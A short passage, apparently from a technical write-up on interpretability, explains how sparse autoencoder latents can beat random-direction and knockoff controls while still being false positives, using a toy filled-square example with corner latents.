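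The first three controls can show which scores distribution-level false positives can reach, but they don't identify the latents responsible. A trained SAE can also beat its controls even if all its latents are false positives. For example, in the filled square, four corner latents explain 87.5 per cent of the variance with one active latent, while four frozen random directions explain about 64 per cent on average (calculated for this reference). The corner latents would also pass a knockoff test. If the label were whether the first coordinate is positive, each would help predict it, although none points along that coordinate.
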